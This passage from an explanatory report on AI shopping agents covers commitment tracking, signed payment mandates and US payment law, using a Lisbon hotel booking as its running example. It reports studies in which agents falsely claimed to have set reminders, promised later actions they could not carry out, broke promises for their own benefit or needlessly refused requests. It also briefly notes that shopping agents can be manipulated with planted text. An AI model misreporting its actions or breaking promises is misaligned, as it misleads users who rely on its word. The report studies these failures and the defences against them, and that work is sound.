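In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined a wider range of specifications in June 2026. Besides MCP and Agent2Agent, they covered IBM's Agent Communication Protocol; the Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages between agents; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. They looked for six capabilities: group membership, structured debate, voting, a record of minority opinions, referral of decisions to a human, and an audit log that lets others reconstruct a decision.

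Each protocol got two points for every capability it fully supported and one for every capability it partly supported, up to a maximum of 12. None of the five scored more than two, and MCP and Agent2Agent got one each. All five lacked voting, minority opinions and referral to a human.

This only partly supports the premise about agent frameworks, because Kang and Diponegoro were writing about communities of agents in companies. Their main example is a group of five agents that must decide whether a software design meets compliance rules, whereas a hotel guest doesn't need agents to vote. None of the six capabilities is a record of who owes what to whom, and the paper explicitly leaves out payment.

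Two of Kang and Diponegoro's findings do matter to consumers. An overdue refund should eventually be referred to a person, but no protocol defines when. MCP lets a server ask the user a question, but they don't count this as referral to a human because no rule triggers it. The other finding concerns audit logs, which would help the user show what the hotel had promised. MCP got its only point for audit logging, partly because its sessions kept track of the connection, but the July version removed those sessions.

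Kang and Diponegoro also judge only what a specification contains, and they acknowledge that companies can build more on top. Agent2Agent allows extensions with new data and states, so someone could add obligations without replacing the protocol. The researchers found that nobody had yet used extensions for any of their six capabilities, but they expected the gap to narrow considerably within six to 12 months.

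### Promises an agent cannot keep

An agent can also create an expectation by promising to do something. Suppose the Lisbon user writes, "Remind me tomorrow to ask the hotel about a refund", and the agent agrees. If the agent runs only when the user sends a message, it won't be running when the reminder is due. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry out.

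A promise can be empty because the agent lacks the tool to keep it, as when it offers to email a summary but has no access to email, or because the agent won't be running when the promise comes due. It can also be empty because it depends on someone the agent can't commit, as in "A colleague will call you back". Similarly, an agent that tells the Lisbon user "The hotel will refund you" creates no duty for the hotel.

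Tang and colleagues also counted how often agents claimed to have set a reminder when they hadn't, and how often agents with a reminder tool promised a reminder without calling the tool. They call the second failure an "unanchored" promise.

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for something to happen later. Of these, 93 asked for reminders or follow-ups. The others asked the agent to monitor an event, arrange a call from a person, deliver something later or remember a fact for next time, with 50 requests of each kind. They tested the requests in five setups:

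- no tools
- basic tools such as a clock and a calculator
- basic tools and a scheduler
- basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations
- basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff

In half of the tests, the instructions also told the model whether it could act or remember anything after the conversation. Four small open-weight models, which others can download and run, produced 23,440 responses. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, helped classify them.

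With no tools and no information about what the system could do later, the small models failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they had not in 8.7%. The overall failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. With basic tools, the small models failed in 32.8% of responses, and adding a scheduler reduced this to 14.8%. Memory and access to human staff helped less, with failure rates of 28.8% and 23.7%.

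The 45.9% figure is probably too high. Two people checked a sample of the responses and disagreed with about three in ten of the failures the software had marked. If all such disagreements are settled in the models' favour, and the failures the software missed are not added, the rate is still at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the choice of requests. Just over half came from templates the researchers wrote, and these led to more failures than requests taken from voice assistants or customer support. Requests to remember something for next time failed in 82% of responses.

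GPT-6.1 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, failed in just 4.4% of responses under the same conditions. It usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. However, it also judged the responses, including its own, and ran with different settings from the small models. The comparison suggests that better models make fewer empty promises but doesn't measure the difference precisely.

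Models that had a scheduler did not always use it. The small models failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that required it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for missing details. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%. Tang and colleagues conclude that every model still makes promises without the necessary call. That is too strong for the scheduler setup, where one small model, Gemma, made no such promises and the margin of error for GPT-6.1 Sol includes zero.

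The researchers then tried three fixes on the small models, each needing more computation than the last. The first told the model what it could and could not do once the conversation ended. The second was a "capability card" that also gave it rules, such as "Never promise a later action you have not scheduled". The third checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite it if it contained a failure. The table shows the change in percentage points. The last column covers requests that a model could have fulfilled but refused.

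| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting replies worked best, but it requires an extra check of every reply and a second attempt at each one flagged. It also corrects only what the agent tells the user. If the agent promised a reminder but didn't schedule it, the user learns from the new reply that there is no reminder, but still doesn't get one.

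The test is easier than real life in one respect, because Tang and colleagues checked whether the model called a suitable tool but not whether it entered the right details. A reminder for 21 March instead of 14 March would have counted as a success. They also used only single requests in English, with simulated tools and no purchases. Products such as Muse and OpenAI's dots keep running after the user leaves, so the results with a scheduler are a better guide to them than the 45.9%.

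Other research deals with promises that an agent could have kept. Tang and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which found that models break public promises when they benefit from doing so. They also cite Zhang and colleagues' *TriggerBench* (2026) as evidence that agents fail to do things they were supposed to do later. A scheduler can help with forgetting, but an agent that breaks promises for its own advantage needs some other check.

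### Tokens for duties and permissions

In *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, Milosevic and Rabhi (2026) propose that software treat duties as objects it can create, pass on and delete. They build on an international standard for describing how organisations and their computer systems work together. The standard uses "deontic tokens" ("deontic" means concerning duty and permission). A burden token represents a duty to do something, a permit allows an action, and an embargo forbids one.

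Their example is a system that matches patients with clinical trials. An AI agent has a permit to assess whether a patient is eligible and a burden to explain its assessment. A physician has the burden of making the final decision, and an embargo stops all AI agents from making it. If another physician takes over, the burden moves to them, and the system records the transfer. Software can then trace who had each duty at any time.

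The tokens can also depend on each other. In the clinical system, an agent may read a patient's data only after someone has discharged the burden of obtaining consent. Similarly, the Lisbon agent's permit to pay up to $400 could become active only after the agent had discharged a burden to confirm free cancellation. Since the hotel's entry listed the room as non-refundable, the permit would never have become active.

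This design is more useful for preventing the original mistake than for following up the refund. The tokens in the paper's examples name a duty and the person or program that has it, but not who is owed the duty or when it is due. A developer would have to add both to track the hotel's 14 days. The hotel would also have to accept a role in the shared system, which is easier to arrange among hospitals and research centres than among all the hotels a tourist might book. The clinical system is a worked design, so it doesn't show how many duties people and agents would still neglect.

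### A record that belongs to a person

Liu notes that an agent may stop when a laptop goes to sleep or a provider replaces its model, while the person who made the booking and the hotel that sold it remain. He therefore proposes that each person have a permanent record, or ledger, that any of that person's agents can add to. He calls the person, the ledger and the agents together a "civilization", though the system is mostly a shared to-do list with signatures.

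In this design, each incoming message is recorded as a task in the user's ledger. When the hotel offers a refund if it resells the room, whichever agent runs next can find the offer there and follow up, so no single agent has to keep running until 20 March.

The number of signatures an entry needs depends on how much is at stake. One is enough for routine information, such as a change to the hotel's phone number. If the hotel claims it has paid the refund, or wants to move the deadline, the user's side has to sign too. An agent may sign only within limits its owner has set. If the two sides disagree, or one doesn't reply within an agreed time, the matter goes to the people involved. A hotel therefore can't get out of owing the refund by ignoring messages, although no one in the system can force it to pay.

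The arrangement covers most of what the Lisbon user would need after the hotel's offer, but both sides have to take part. A ledger kept by the user alone would still be useful as a reminder, but it wouldn't contain the hotel's signature. Liu already uses a version that coordinates his own agents, but the part that connects different people is still only a design. The paper's experiment, with 1,908 trials, tested whether a model gives too much weight to the first claim it receives, not whether the ledger prevents missed obligations.

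Liu's treatment of responsibility is harder to accept for consumer products. In his framework, every chain of responsibility ends with the person who owns the agents, because he treats the agents as only instruments. That is reasonable for a developer who builds and configures them. The Lisbon user did neither, and the framework leaves out the company whose system ignored the cancellation terms. Liu notes that a company could take the place of the person at the centre. The agent provider could then keep its own ledger, which would include its duties to the user, and both sides would have a copy.

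### Would a calendar be enough?

Engineers may object that none of this requires a new theory. A commitment's six parts fit easily into a database, and a scheduler can send a reminder when the deadline approaches. Airlines and hotels have used such systems for decades.

This is largely right as a point about technology. Tang and colleagues found that adding a scheduler to the basic tools cut the small models' failure rate by more than half. So the argument about lost duties does not show that today's agent frameworks cannot handle obligations. Meta or OpenAI could add a list of open duties to their products without waiting for anyone to change a protocol.

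But the database has to contain the right entries. The agent must recognise that the hotel's polite reply includes a promise, identify its condition and count the deadline from the right day. Someone must also act when a deadline passes. If the only reminder goes to an agent that the user has since switched off, the refund is lost, just as it would be without a database. A user who changes providers may lose the entries too, unless the provider lets users take them along. These are ordinary design decisions, but a provider has little reason to spend money on them unless customers demand it or the provider has to answer for missed deadlines.

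Lawyers have a different objection, that the law already determines who owes what, even if a protocol has no field for it. Once a room is booked, the hotel must provide it and the user must pay for it. Liu similarly writes that the open questions in the law on automated agents are about evidence rather than principle.

This works for the duties between the user and the hotel, where the contract names the parties. It works less well for the provider's duties, because laws that attribute an agent's act to whoever "uses" it don't settle whether that means the user or the provider. No general contract rule establishes whether the provider must read the cancellation terms, report them or chase a refund. Enforcement also usually begins only after someone complains, and a user who has forgotten the hotel's offer will never claim the $380 they are entitled to. With a record that includes a deadline,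 the user would know there is something to claim, and signatures could help prove the claim.

The most serious objection is that giving obligations to software could excuse companies. If the record names "Lisbon booking agent" as the debtor, the provider can say that the agent broke its promise. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. Liu reports that a proposal to make electronic systems legal persons failed after many experts opposed it. Even without legal personhood, a customer service department that blames the agent could discourage many users from pursuing a small claim.

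Milosevic and Rabhi avoid part of this problem by letting an agent receive a burden (a duty) while legal responsibility stays with the people or organisations it acts for. A consumer product could make the same distinction with two fields, one for whoever performs the duty and one for whoever answers for it. For a reminder about the refund, the agent would go in the first field and the provider in the second. The second field should never contain a program's name, and the provider shouldn't be able to put the user there without the user's agreement.

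## Proving who acted and on whose instruction

Suppose the Lisbon user complains to the agent provider, which asks for proof that the request included a right to cancel. Neither the hotel nor the bank saw the request, so the only copy may be in a chat log that the provider holds.

Evidence of agency is a record of which agent acted, for whom, and on what instruction. A hotel needs to identify the agent and the customer before it accepts an order. The user needs proof of the instruction, usually after something has gone wrong. If the evidence is missing, payment law determines who bears the loss.

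Good evidence also protects hotels and providers. A guest who regrets a booking could claim that the agent ignored a condition the guest never gave, and a company without records could not disprove the claim.

### What a password login leaves behind

When a person logs in to a shop's website with a password, the shop gives the browser a session cookie, a code that the browser sends with every later request. The shop's log shows the account, the time, the network address and the browser's description of itself. An agent that logs in with the same password gets the same kind of cookie and leaves the same kind of entries. These entries point to the account holder and don't record that an agent acted or what it was told to do. A bank that later examines a $900 transfer can't tell from such a log whether the customer, an agent or a thief made it.

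A website might recognise a cloud-based agent such as Muse by its data-centre address, but Comet runs on the customer's own computer, so it leaves no such clue. A user-agent string that identified the agent would prove little, because any program can send any string.

The same problem affects statistics about agents. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) reports that Uber told investors third-party AI agents accounted for only four rides and about 500 Uber Eats orders in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million. But Uber can count only the agents it recognises. If an agent logged in as the customer and left no other clue, Uber would have counted its order as the customer's.

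The agent provider's log can fill this gap, but the provider may be the company the user is complaining about. The log is more convincing if the provider could not have changed it afterwards and a hotel or bank can check it independently. Most technical proposals use digital signatures for this.

### The general form of a signed delegation

A digital signature depends on two matching long numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the message changes, and processes it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly this text. A hotel could detect, for example, that someone had changed $400 to $4,000 in a signed message. But the signature doesn't prove who was holding the phone that signed the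 message or whether that person had read it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general scheme for delegating a task in this way. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", which let people give an app limited access without sharing a password. The scheme uses three tokens, which here are signed digital documents, not substitute card numbers. A user ID token identifies the person, an agent ID token identifies and describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and specifies what the agent may do and for how long. A website can check all three and refuse any request that goes beyond what they allow.

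The three tokens correspond to the three questions. In the Lisbon case, the delegation token would have to include the price limit and the right to cancel. People usually give such instructions in ordinary language, which a website can't reliably enforce. South and colleagues therefore propose translating them into structured permissions that software can check and people can audit. If a condition is lost in this translation, it will also be missing from the evidence.

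### Agents that identify themselves

Web Bot Auth covers only the agent's identity. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, it gives an agent a stable identifier. The agent's software signs selected parts of each web request with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, worked with Visa and Mastercard to adapt the method for shopping. Each signed request is tied to a time, and a thief who copies one cannot reuse it.

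A valid signature can show that a request came from a particular company's agent, but it doesn't identify the user or contain their instruction. Websites also can't identify an agent by its lack of a signature, since most unsigned requests come from people. Web Bot Auth alone would therefore not have prevented Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which had decided not to label its agent.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds information about the customer and the payment. As VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains, Visa keeps a registry of approved agents. When one of them visits a shop, it signs its request and indicates whether it wants product details or intends to buy. It also sends data showing whether the customer already has an account there, and may include payment details. The shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature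 against the registry. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature with the agent's public key.

The agent signs the data about the customer and the payment separately, but with the same private key, according to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*. The customer signs nothing, so in effect the agent vouches for them. The part of the message that Visa calls "Agent Intent" shows only whether the agent came to browse or to pay. A shop could not learn from it that the user wanted free cancellation.

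Mastercard's Agent Pay uses an "agentic token", which FStech's *PayOS and Mastercard complete agentic payment transaction* describes as a digital credential that lets an AI agent pay on a user's behalf. The bank Westpac NZ (2026) reported New Zealand's first fully authenticated agent transactions on Mastercard's network and said the system makes agents visible in the payment process. That is an improvement on an ordinary stored card, with which a bank can't tell an agent's purchase from the customer's. According to Cloudflare, Agent Pay can also link an agent to a customer's identity. But a token that identifies the agent and the card doesn't show why the agent chose a particular room.

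Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant's payment processor ties its token to the limits that OpenAI sends. For the Lisbon booking, the processor could enforce a $400 cap, but it would rely on OpenAI's account of what the user had allowed. The merchant has the order and OpenAI has the conversation, so a dispute about cancellation would depend mainly on OpenAI's records.

### Google's signed mandates

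Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further by having the user approve a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, whose working groups will continue to develop it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

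Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, while a closed one approves a specific purchase. If the user is present, the user approves the closed mandates directly. The Lisbon user had left the agent to complete the booking alone, so the purchase would go through these steps:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from the user's request.
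2. A "trusted surface" displays them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. This screen must run on ordinary code without a language model. It signs the mandates.
3. The agent finds a room, and the booking site sends it a signed checkout with the details and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase with its own key. They contain a hash of the checkout, so nobody can substitute another room unnoticed.
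5. The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and creates a payment token.
6. The booking site checks the checkout mandates against the user's conditions and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this purchase.
7. The booking site and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to perform every check. An open mandate names the agent's public key so that another program can't use a stolen copy. The mandate should expire as soon as practical, and the sample mandate lasts one hour. To prevent double bookings, the agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one.

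The signature in step 2 can also come from the agent provider's key, which signs for the user under AP2's "Trusted Agent Provider model". The user still approves the mandate on a screen, but the merchant has to trust the provider's word that this happened. One company may also play several or all of AP2's roles. The Lisbon provider could run the agent, display the approval screen, sign for the user and supply the card details. Its evidence would then be weaker, although it couldn't alter a mandate unnoticed once a separate booking site had a copy.

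In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what each party saw and approved. But AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records, how others can get them, or how a dispute should proceed. It lists the agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate. The Lisbon user might therefore have to request the evidence from the provider or the booking site, either of which could lose money if the user won. The bank might have only the payment mandate, which covers the amount but not the terms of the room.

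The specification also doesn't cover how an agent works out what the user wants, or how one agent passes a mandate to another. A condition could therefore be lost in that handover without breaking any AP2 rule.

The table compares the five schemes.

| Scheme | Who signs or vouches | Who checks | What it leaves unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The agent signs its web request | The website or a company that filters its traffic | The user and the instruction |
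| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs the request and the data about customer and payment | The merchant, using Visa's registry | The user's conditions |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A special token identifies the payment as an agent's | The card network and the merchant | The user's conditions |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI passes on the payment limits | The merchant's payment processor | Conditions other than the payment limits |
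| AP2 | The user or the agent provider signs the conditions, the agent signs the purchase, and the merchant signs its offer | The merchant, credential provider, network and payment processor | The original request and any condition left out of the mandate |

These schemes can work together. Visa and Mastercard build on Web Bot Auth, and Visa says it wants its protocol to complement the Agentic Commerce Protocol. A verified identity also lets an agent build a reputation, since a shop must recognise an agent to keep a record of its behaviour.

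### The Lisbon booking as a mandate

Suppose the user plans to arrive on 10 March and stay two nights. The table shows the request in AP2's fields and how those fields apply to the $380 room.

| The user's request | Field and value | Who checks | Result for the $380 room |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $400 | Amount range: maximum 40000, in US cents | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network | Passes, at 38000 |
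| Pay with the stored card | Allowed payment instruments: that card | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network | Passes |
| Buy from an acceptable seller | Allowed merchants: the booking site | Booking site | Passes |
| A room in Lisbon for two nights | Line items: identification codes of acceptable rooms | Booking site | Passes if the room is on the list |
| Pay only for this booking | Reference: hash of the open checkout mandate | Payment processor | Passes |
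| Cancellable until the day before | No standard field | Nobody | Not tested |

The user never named a booking site or a room, so the agent would have to find and propose some first. The user would then sign a list that mixes their own conditions with the agent's choices. If a merchant is unsure what a general request covers, AP2 lets the merchant bring the user back to confirm.

Software can easily check the price cap by comparing two numbers, but the units and currencies must match. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50. A developer who entered 400 for a $400 limit would set it at $4. A room priced at €300 would fail a $400 limit even if it cost less than that at the day's exchange rate. These errors are less serious than a missing cancellation condition because they block a purchase rather than let the wrong one through.

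The merchant's signed checkout could contain the cancellation terms. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation includes a return policy, but only as the text "30-day returns". For purchases that use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related format for online shopping, UCP's *AP2 mandates* requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's complete signed checkout. If the booking site had put its terms there, it could not later deny them. But software can enforce the user's condition only if the mandate contains that condition and the checkout states the corresponding terms in a form the software can compare with it.

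AP2 allows developers to add new constraints. They have to specify a unique name, the data it contains and the rule for checking it. A constraint for the Lisbon booking might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Name | lodging.free_cancellation |
| Data | Full refund if the guest cancels by 23:59 on 9 March, Lisbon time |
| Rule | Pass only if the merchant's signed checkout promises a full refund until that time or later; fail if it gives no deadline |

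The non-refundable room would fail this check, and the agent would have to find another or ask the user. The user's condition is also ambiguous. "Until the day before" could mean until midnight or until the hotel's reception closes, and the time zone could be Lisbon's or the user's. Someone has to settle these details before software can apply the condition, ideally by showing the user the exact deadline.

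The new constraint would work only with merchants that supported it. A simpler solution might be possible where hotels sell the same room at both refundable and non-refundable rates. If the booking site gave each rate its own code, the agent could list only the refundable ones under line items. But the agent compiles that list, so it could include a non-refundable rate through the same oversight that caused the original mistake.

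The booking site also has a conflict of interest, because it checks whether its own sale meets the user's conditions and earns money if it does. A careless or dishonest site could skip the check. Someone else could still use the signed records to do the check after a complaint, which makes cheating riskier.

### Proof of a signature and proof of intent

One of AP2's principles is that transactions should rest on "non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning proof that the signer cannot credibly deny later.

 

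A signature shows that someone with access to the key approved a particular text, but not that the text included everything the user wanted.

Suppose the Lisbon agent drafts the mandate and leaves out the right to cancel. The screen shows the booking site, a list of rooms, the card and a maximum of $400, and the user approves. Every signature is valid and the $380 room passes every check, but it isn't what the user asked for. The provider could use the signed mandate as evidence against the user.

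A purchase can also match the user's intent but lack valid authorisation, for example if the agent books exactly the room the user wanted a minute after the mandate expires. A court or a complaints department therefore has to examine the signature separately from whether the purchase matched the user's intent.

Security tests of shopping agents built on such protocols have found that attackers can manipulate an agent with planted text, and signatures alone do not prevent this.

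AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy so that the user can catch misunderstandings. This would help if the agent had written "two nights in Madrid", but an omission is harder to spot because the user has to remember a condition that isn't on the screen.

A defender of mandates could reply that paper contracts have the same weakness. A signature on a lease doesn't prove that the tenant understood every clause, but it fixes the wording, so the parties can't argue about what the terms were. A mandate would narrow the Lisbon dispute in the same way. It would show that the signed conditions didn't include a right to cancel, and the signed checkout could show that the room was non-refundable. The parties would only have to establish whether the user had asked for a right to cancel.

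The user's original message would answer that question, so the provider should preserve it along with the mandate. But the message may contain private details that a hotel has no reason to see. The provider could put a hash of the message in the mandate and give the user the full text. The hotel would see only a meaningless code, but after a complaint the user could reveal the message and anyone could check that it matched. This would prove that the agent had dropped the condition. The hash would be less useful for a condition the user never stated, such as enough time to change planes.

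### Pizzas on a bank mandate

A British trial in November 2026 used a mandate that the customer's bank held and enforced. An AI agent ordered nine mini margherita pizzas from Papa John's and paid from the customer's bank account without a card. TrueLayer, a London payments company, ran the trial with banks including Lloyds and NatWest, according to Dina (2026) in *Papa John's AI agent pays from a bank account*. The trial took place in the Supercharged Sandbox of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. TrueLayer describes the sandbox as a secure cloud environment where firms can develop AI products with data and regulatory support.

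The customer first linked a bank account to a Papa John's account and set spending limits with the bank. The payment was a variable recurring payment, which lets a company collect different amounts under one approval, or mandate. The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* explains that the customer authorises the mandate in the banking app, so the agent never receives a password. The bank refuses any payment that exceeds the limits, and the customer can cancel the mandate through the bank or the merchant at any time.

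This arrangement has two advantages over a password login. The customer has a record at the bank, which sells neither the agent nor the pizzas, and the bank controls the money, so it can enforce the limits even if the agent malfunctions.

However, the trial did not test whether an agent could choose a purchase alone. According to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*, the customer told the agent about the occasion and the group's dietary requirements, the agent suggested an order, and the group confirmed it before the agent paid. The bank's mandate covered spending, and the reports mention no field for dietary requirements. If one guest had asked for dairy-free food and the agent had ordered only margheritas, the payment would have passed the bank's check, just as the Lisbon room passed the $400 cap.

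The agent also belonged to Papa John's. Neely argues that a merchant's agent is a sales channel, not the buyer's assistant. This matters for evidence because the customer stated the requirements to the seller's system. A record that the customer authorised payments to Papa John's would not show that the agent was working in the customer's interest.

TrueLayer describes the purchase as the first of its kind with a named UK retailer. Two months earlier, GoCardless (2026), another payments company, had claimed the UK's first agent payment between bank accounts, a donation to the charity Trussell. Donors chose to give £5, £10 or £15 a month and entered their bank details in a chat, and the agent set up a Direct Debit. In both trials, a person was involved in the decision to pay.

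The UK government plans to consult on common rules for identifying agents. GoCardless's *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the Treasury's plan of 14 July includes "Know Your Agent" identity protocols and standards for how machines prove their identity to each other. Such standards could help a bank confirm that a payment request came from Papa John's agent. The customer would still need a copy of the conversation to prove that a guest had asked for food without dairy.

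## When a payment counts as authorised and who bears the loss

If the Lisbon hotel refuses a refund, the user will probably ask the bank to reverse the $380 charge. The bank's answer depends on whether the payment was authorised, meaning that the law or the contract treats it as the customer's own. If it was, the bank doesn't have to refund it as unauthorised, even if the customer never wanted the purchase.

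This test differs from the one in agency law. The Lisbon agent had no actual authority to book a room without a right to cancel, but payment law can still treat the payment as authorised. In the United States, the result also depends on how the money moved, because debit cards, credit cards and wire transfers come under different rules.

### Regulation E: debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit card payments and most other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

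A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who made it. An access device is a card, code or other means of access to the account, which would include a banking password. This exception ends once the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, an official interpretation, applies the exclusion to people, such as family members or co-workers, who go beyond their instructions. If a woman lends her brother her debit card to buy $50 of groceries and he spends $900 on a television, she bears the whole $900 unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting his payments. The bank could not have known about the $50 limit, and she chose whom to trust with the card.

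If a thief makes the transfer, the consumer's loss depends mainly on how quickly the consumer reports it. The table summarises the limits in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

| When the consumer tells the bank | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or code is lost or stolen | $50 |
| After those two business days | $500 |
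| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit for later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example of how the first two limits work together. A thief steals a card on Monday, and the owner finds out that day but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the owner can lose $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the owner can lose at most $150, because only $50 of the first two days' losses counts.

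Carelessness doesn't raise these limits under Regulation E. A customer who writes the PIN on a debit card keeps the full protection if a thief uses it, but has no such protection after giving the card to an agent that breaks the customer's conditions, however carefully those were set out.

### Regulation Z: credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, gives credit card users two kinds of protection, one of which covers unauthorised use. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines use as unauthorised when the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. A bank can therefore argue that a payment was authorised because the cardholder made the agent look authorised. Regulation E's main definition, by contrast, mentions only actual authority.

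The act, as published by govinfo, limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and only for charges made before the card issuer learns of the problem. For most online fraud, the limit is zero. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* explains that a card number typed into a website doesn't identify the person typing it, so the issuer cannot charge the cardholder anything if that person had no authority. But under the same comment, a cardholder who gives the card to someone who then exceeds the authority given is liable until the issuer has notice. Regulation E has a very similar rule.

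The other kind of protection covers purchases that go wrong even though the payment was authorised. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If the cardholder wins, the merchant usually bears the loss, as Goodwin explains. A cardholder can also refuse to pay the issuer for any reason that would be valid against the merchant, after first trying to settle the matter with the merchant. This right has limits on distance and amount, and it covers only what the cardholder still owes on the purchase. State law determines where an online purchase took place, so the distance limit could be a problem for a user in Ohio who books a room in Portugal.

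Neither right fits the Lisbon case well. The hotel offered a non-refundable room and is ready to provide it, so it has delivered what it agreed to. The user could argue that they never "accepted" the room, since they asked for a different kind. Goodwin expects merchants to see many disputes of this sort and describes some as buyer's remorse presented as a failure of delivery. The Lisbon user has a better reason than remorse to dispute the charge, but the hotel did nothing wrong.

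### Article 4A: wires and business accounts

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model text that every state has adopted in nearly identical form, covers wire transfers and payments from business accounts. According to Goodwin, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password plus a code from a phone. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it.

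Suppose the owner of a small bakery gives an agent access to the business account, and the agent wires $3,800 to a flour supplier instead of $380. The bank followed the procedure, so the bakery will probably have to recover the difference from the supplier. The owner also can't rely on Regulation E's $50 liability limit, which covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

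### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E's exclusion applies to a "person" to whom the consumer gave the means of access. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit called a shopping assistant "a tool, not a person", though it was interpreting a law against hacking. A consumer could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't cover AI agents and that the bank must refund payments an agent makes by mistake.

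This argument has a serious problem because the definition of an unauthorised transfer uses the same word, requiring the transfer to come from "a person other than the consumer". The table shows the consequences for each possible initiator of the Lisbon payment.

| Who initiated the payment? | Result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The user, with the agent as a tool | Authorised, because the consumer made the transfer |
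| The agent provider, through its software | Probably authorised, because the provider is an organisation and the user gave it the card |
| The agent itself, which is not a person | Outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer, because no other person initiated it |

None of these answers gets the user the $380 back, though the second gives them the best chance. The provider is a person under the regulation, and it had no actual authority to buy a non-refundable room. The user would still have to show that they never gave the provider an access device, which is hard if they typed a card number into the provider's app. It would be easier if they had stored the card with a separate wallet company, which created a single-use number for the agent. But the bank could reply that the user gave the agent access through the wallet, and the regulation's text doesn't settle the point.

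The user would also have to show that they received no benefit. *New Reg E Liability*, a commentary by a bank lawyer (Lande, 2026), identifies this as an obstacle for consumers. A hotel room has value even if the guest can't cancel the booking. The bank could reasonably say that the user got two nights in Lisbon and lost only the flexibility they had wanted.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is still open. Goodwin considers the question between the user and the bank "largely settled". On its reading, customers who share their login or card details with a person or an AI agent bear the consequences, unless they had already told the bank that the access was over or the bank broke its own security procedures. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a Consumer Bankers Association white paper based on a symposium of banks, technology firms, regulators and consumer advocates, treats the question as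 less settled. It raises the questions of whether authorising an agent amounts to providing an access device, and what happens if the agent exceeds its instructions or an attacker takes it over. For credit cards, it describes the matter as "at best, unclear".

Lande goes further and warns that banks may unintentionally end up insuring agents' mistakes. He imagines an agent that uses a debit card to order 260 chicken nuggets. The customer might claim that the transfer was "incorrect", which Regulation E lists as a separate error from an unauthorised transfer. That claim seems weak because the bank paid the restaurant exactly what it was asked to pay. The customer might also claim that the provider tricked them into sharing the card by implying that its agent wouldn't place such an order. They would then have to show that the provider had lied, not just that the product was disappointing.

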